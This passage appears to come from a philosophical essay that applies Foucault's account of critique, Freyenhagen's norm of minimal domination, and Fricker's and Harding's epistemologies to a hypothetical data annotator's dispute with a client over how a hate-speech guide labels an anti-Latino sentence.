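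Foucault called critique the art of not being governed in a particular way, or "quite so much", which does not require rejecting all government. He gave three historical examples. Some Christians challenged the Church by asking what the Bible really said, and eventually whether it was true. Some people told kings that everyone had rights no ruler could remove. Others accepted an authority's statements only if they found the reasons for them valid.

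An annotator can follow the last example without claiming the right to run the project. Gonzalo can agree that somebody must write the guide and still ask why it excludes this sentence. His question makes sense only if a good reason differs from an order, which is one more sign that Foucault did not hold the truth claim. The lecture is an incomplete reply to Fraser because Foucault describes the norms of the people in these examples, including the universal rights she thought he had dismissed, without saying whether he shares them.

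Lorenzini and Tiisala point out that critique in this lecture can question both the effects of power that truth has and the claims to truth that power relies on. Gonzalo could ask what will happen to Latinos if a filter learns to treat the sentence as harmless. He could also ask whether the client's guide identifies hate, as the client claims. Someone who asks only about effects may forget to check whether the label is correct.

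Freyenhagen (2026) argues in *A minimum of domination* that Foucault stated his norm openly. In an interview in January 1984, five months before he died, Foucault said that no society could exist without power relations. He said people should look for laws, techniques of management and personal ethics that would let them conduct these relations "with a minimum of domination".

By power, Foucault meant attempts to direct what other people do. Freyenhagen reads him as saying that power comes closer to domination as the people subject to it lose the ability to resist it or reverse the relationship. A nineteenth-century wife could deceive her husband or take his money, but she could not reverse the relationship. A university student today has less power than a professor but can contest a mark, complain, or criticise the teaching in a survey that affects the professor's career.

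An annotator is in a similar position to the student. Appen's workers can now appeal when an auditor says they have made a mistake, while Juan lost his Workerhub account without an explanation. By Foucault's standard, Juan's situation was worse, whatever the quality of his labels. That standard is the kind of criterion Fraser had asked for, and it applies equally to an annotator who gains power over others.

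Freyenhagen treats domination as an evil without trying to prove that it is one. He argues that a norm can be purely negative, and that demanding a foundation for it already assumes a particular idea of philosophy. This is reasonable, since people can recognise cruelty without a theory of the good life. But the norm applies to procedures, and an annotator with a perfect right of appeal may still be wrong about a post.

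### A history of people who refused

Most of Foucault's defenders accept that his genealogies only prepare readers for change, because someone who learns that a practice is a historical accident may still decide to keep it. Lorenzini thinks these defenders concede too much. He argues that genealogies can be "possibilising", meaning that they show readers real people who refused to live as they were told.

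Foucault's lectures give many examples of resistance. He devoted half of one course to the Nu-pieds, or "barefoot ones", who rebelled in Normandy in 1639. In another, he returned repeatedly to the women whom doctors called hysterics and who resisted having their bodies treated as a medical problem. According to Lorenzini, readers who find that a similar kind of power still governs them become part of a "we" with these earlier rebels. This commits them to continuing the struggle, in the sense that "something is to be done", but does not specify what.

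A genealogy of annotation could do this by describing the workers in Buenos Aires who organised and won permanent posts. An annotator who thought the rules could not be changed would learn that other people had changed some of them.

Lorenzini considers whether neo-Nazis could use the same method and claim to fight for the defeated Nazis of the last century. He says they could not, because they start with a fixed "we" that excludes others, whereas a possibilising genealogy forms a "we" that stays open. This answer rules out the neo-Nazis, but only by treating openness as better than exclusion, a norm that needs its own defence. The history also has less effect on anyone who sympathises with the other side. For example, the client's managers could read about the workers in Buenos Aires and decide to write stricter contracts.

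### Being denied belief or a word

The English philosopher Miranda Fricker wanted to study how power affects knowledge without reducing one to the other. Lorenzini and Tiisala cite her among the philosophers who have accused Foucault of relativism or of making that reduction. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she describes two ways of wronging people as knowers.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person who is speaking. An honest mistake about a speaker's reliability does not count. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury does not believe the truthful testimony of Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape.

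Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concept. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly groped her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not name what had happened, gave "personal reasons", and was refused. Women who met to discuss her case in 1975 settled on the term "sexual harassment". The concept had been missing partly because men largely controlled the institutions in which such concepts develop.

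Both ideas depend on truth. The jury fails Robinson because he knows what happened and it refuses to learn from him. If its verdict made him guilty, the jury would have had nothing to learn from him.

Philosophers have applied Fricker's ideas to AI. Giorgia Pozzi argued in *Automated Opioid Risk Scores* (2023) that American doctors may trust a computer-generated score of a patient's risk of drug misuse over the patient's own account of their pain. WIRED had reported the case of a woman whose score was high partly because it counted drugs prescribed for her dogs. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed extended the idea to chatbots, which can repeat prejudices from their training data and give worse information in some languages. Warmhold Jan Thomas Mollema warned in 2025 that language models may also erode non-Western concepts by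 describing everything in Western terms. Pozzi's argument has the clearest evidence, because errors like the one in the woman's score can be checked against prescription records.

### Starting from the margins

The American philosopher Sandra Harding thought scientists' usual idea of objectivity was too weak, because colleagues with different biases can correct one another but are unlikely to notice an assumption they all share. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992), she proposed "strong objectivity", in which researchers begin with questions that arise in the lives of people with little power and study their own social position as critically as anything else they study.

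The reasoning is that people with little power often have to understand those above them, who can get by without understanding them. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black domestic workers in the United States, who saw white families from the inside without belonging to them. Harding's theory is one version of standpoint theory, which holds that social position affects what people can know.

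The coded slur shows why this could matter for labels. Suppose that 5% of the general pool of annotators recognise it, compared with 60% of the group it insults. If a platform picks three annotators at random, the chances are:

| Source of the three annotators | At least one recognises the slur | A majority recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| General pool | 14% | 0.7% |
| Targeted group | 94% | 65% |

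Hiring 30 people from the general pool would raise the chance that at least one knows the slur to 79%, but the others would almost certainly outvote that person. Choosing different annotators therefore helps more than hiring more people from the same pool.

*Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, draws on this tradition and advises data scientists to prioritize local and first-hand knowledge. Nitesh Goyal and colleagues tested the idea in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They compared annotators who were African American, LGBTQ, or neither, and found that identity significantly affected how they rated comments about these groups. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein built a model that predicts which group a text is about and how members of that group would rate it. The model shows a minority's predicted opinion, but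 possibly no one in that minority has read the text.

A group's ratings can differ from other people's without being better. In the table, four in ten members of the targeted group miss the slur, and some people grow up hearing an insult so often that they stop noticing it. Many standpoint theorists accept this. Alison Wylie, a philosopher of science, argued in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) that belonging to a group doesn't automatically give anyone insight. People have to work out a standpoint by thinking critically about their experience, often together.

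An older experiment is consistent with her view. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared crowd workers' labels with those of feminist and anti-racist activists. The crowd workers labelled more tweets as hate speech, and models trained on the activists' labels performed better. The activists may have understood hate speech better, or they may have applied one definition more consistently.

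The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò warns that when institutions want to hear from a marginalised group, they tend to ask the members they already meet, who are often better off than the rest. A company that consults its own Latino engineers in California, for example, may learn little about the people its filter affects.

### What Gonzalo can say

Gonzalo's dispute with the client shows how much these positions differ:

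| Position | What Gonzalo can say | What he still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Foucault in 1971 | The client's answer serves the client, and he wants his own to win. | Why anyone else should want that. |
| Fraser, Taylor and Habermas | The guide breaks a norm that he can name and defend. | That the norm applies here and outweighs others, such as free speech. |
| Foucault in 1978 | He will accept the decision if the client gives him a good reason. | That the client's reason is a bad one. |
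| Freyenhagen | He must be able to contest the decision without losing his income. | That he would deserve to win. |
| Lorenzini | Other workers have resisted such rules, and he can continue their struggle. | What the new rule should be. |
| Fricker | He understands the sentence, and the client discounted what he knows or never asked. | That prejudice explains this. |
| Harding | The client should start from the people whom the post tells to leave. | That doing so reveals something the guide missed. |

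Fricker's theory fits the dispute imperfectly. The software that marked Gonzalo wrong may have had no data showing that he was Latino, and it would have marked anyone wrong for the same answer. Fricker also describes "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice, in which prejudice keeps others from asking a group for its opinion at all. A form without a comment box could be an example, but a client may also leave out the box because reading comments costs money. Gonzalo has the concepts he needs, so his problem is closer to what the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus calls wilful hermeneutical ignorance, in which more powerful people refuse to use concepts that marginalised people already have.

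Harding's theory has a different difficulty. Gonzalo is "Latino" by an American definition, but he lives in Venezuela. He may know how it feels to read that people like him should leave, especially if his relatives have emigrated, but he may know less about how Americans use the phrase than a white Texan who has spent years studying extremist forums. The client should listen to both, but neither person's identity settles what the phrase means.

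If the guide already covers calls to expel an ethnic group, Gonzalo can quote it and needs none of these theories. If it does not, the client could test its reviewers by sending them versions of his sentence that differ only in the group named, and see which ones they call hateful. If they called "kick the Canadians out" hateful but not Gonzalo's sentence, he would have evidence of the prejudice that Fricker's theory requires, unless the client could point to a relevant difference between the cases.

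### An argument for every side

In the lecture on critique, Foucault said that suspicion of reason because of its effects of power had flourished mainly on the left in Germany, but in France had belonged to "a certain kind of thinking on the Right". The left and the right can both still use the argument from power. In his order against "woke AI", Trump objected to developers who build their own ideology into their models, much as Miceli and Posada objected to requesters who build their worldview into datasets.

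Suppose another annotator, a conservative Christian, labels "kick the Christians out" as hateful and the client marks him wrong. He can say that the guide reflects the politics of the company's staff, that he had no chance to explain, and that reviewers look down on believers, and any of this may be true. Harding's method is harder for him to use, because it starts with people who have little power, and Christians are a majority in the United States. But he could reply that they are a minority in the company that wrote the guide. To judge this, people would need evidence about who can hire, overrule or ban whom.

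The experiment with changed groups would help him as much as it helps Gonzalo, but it tests only whether the client is consistent. A client that called every version harmless would pass, and both men would then have to argue that its definition leaves out something people ordinarily mean by "hateful".
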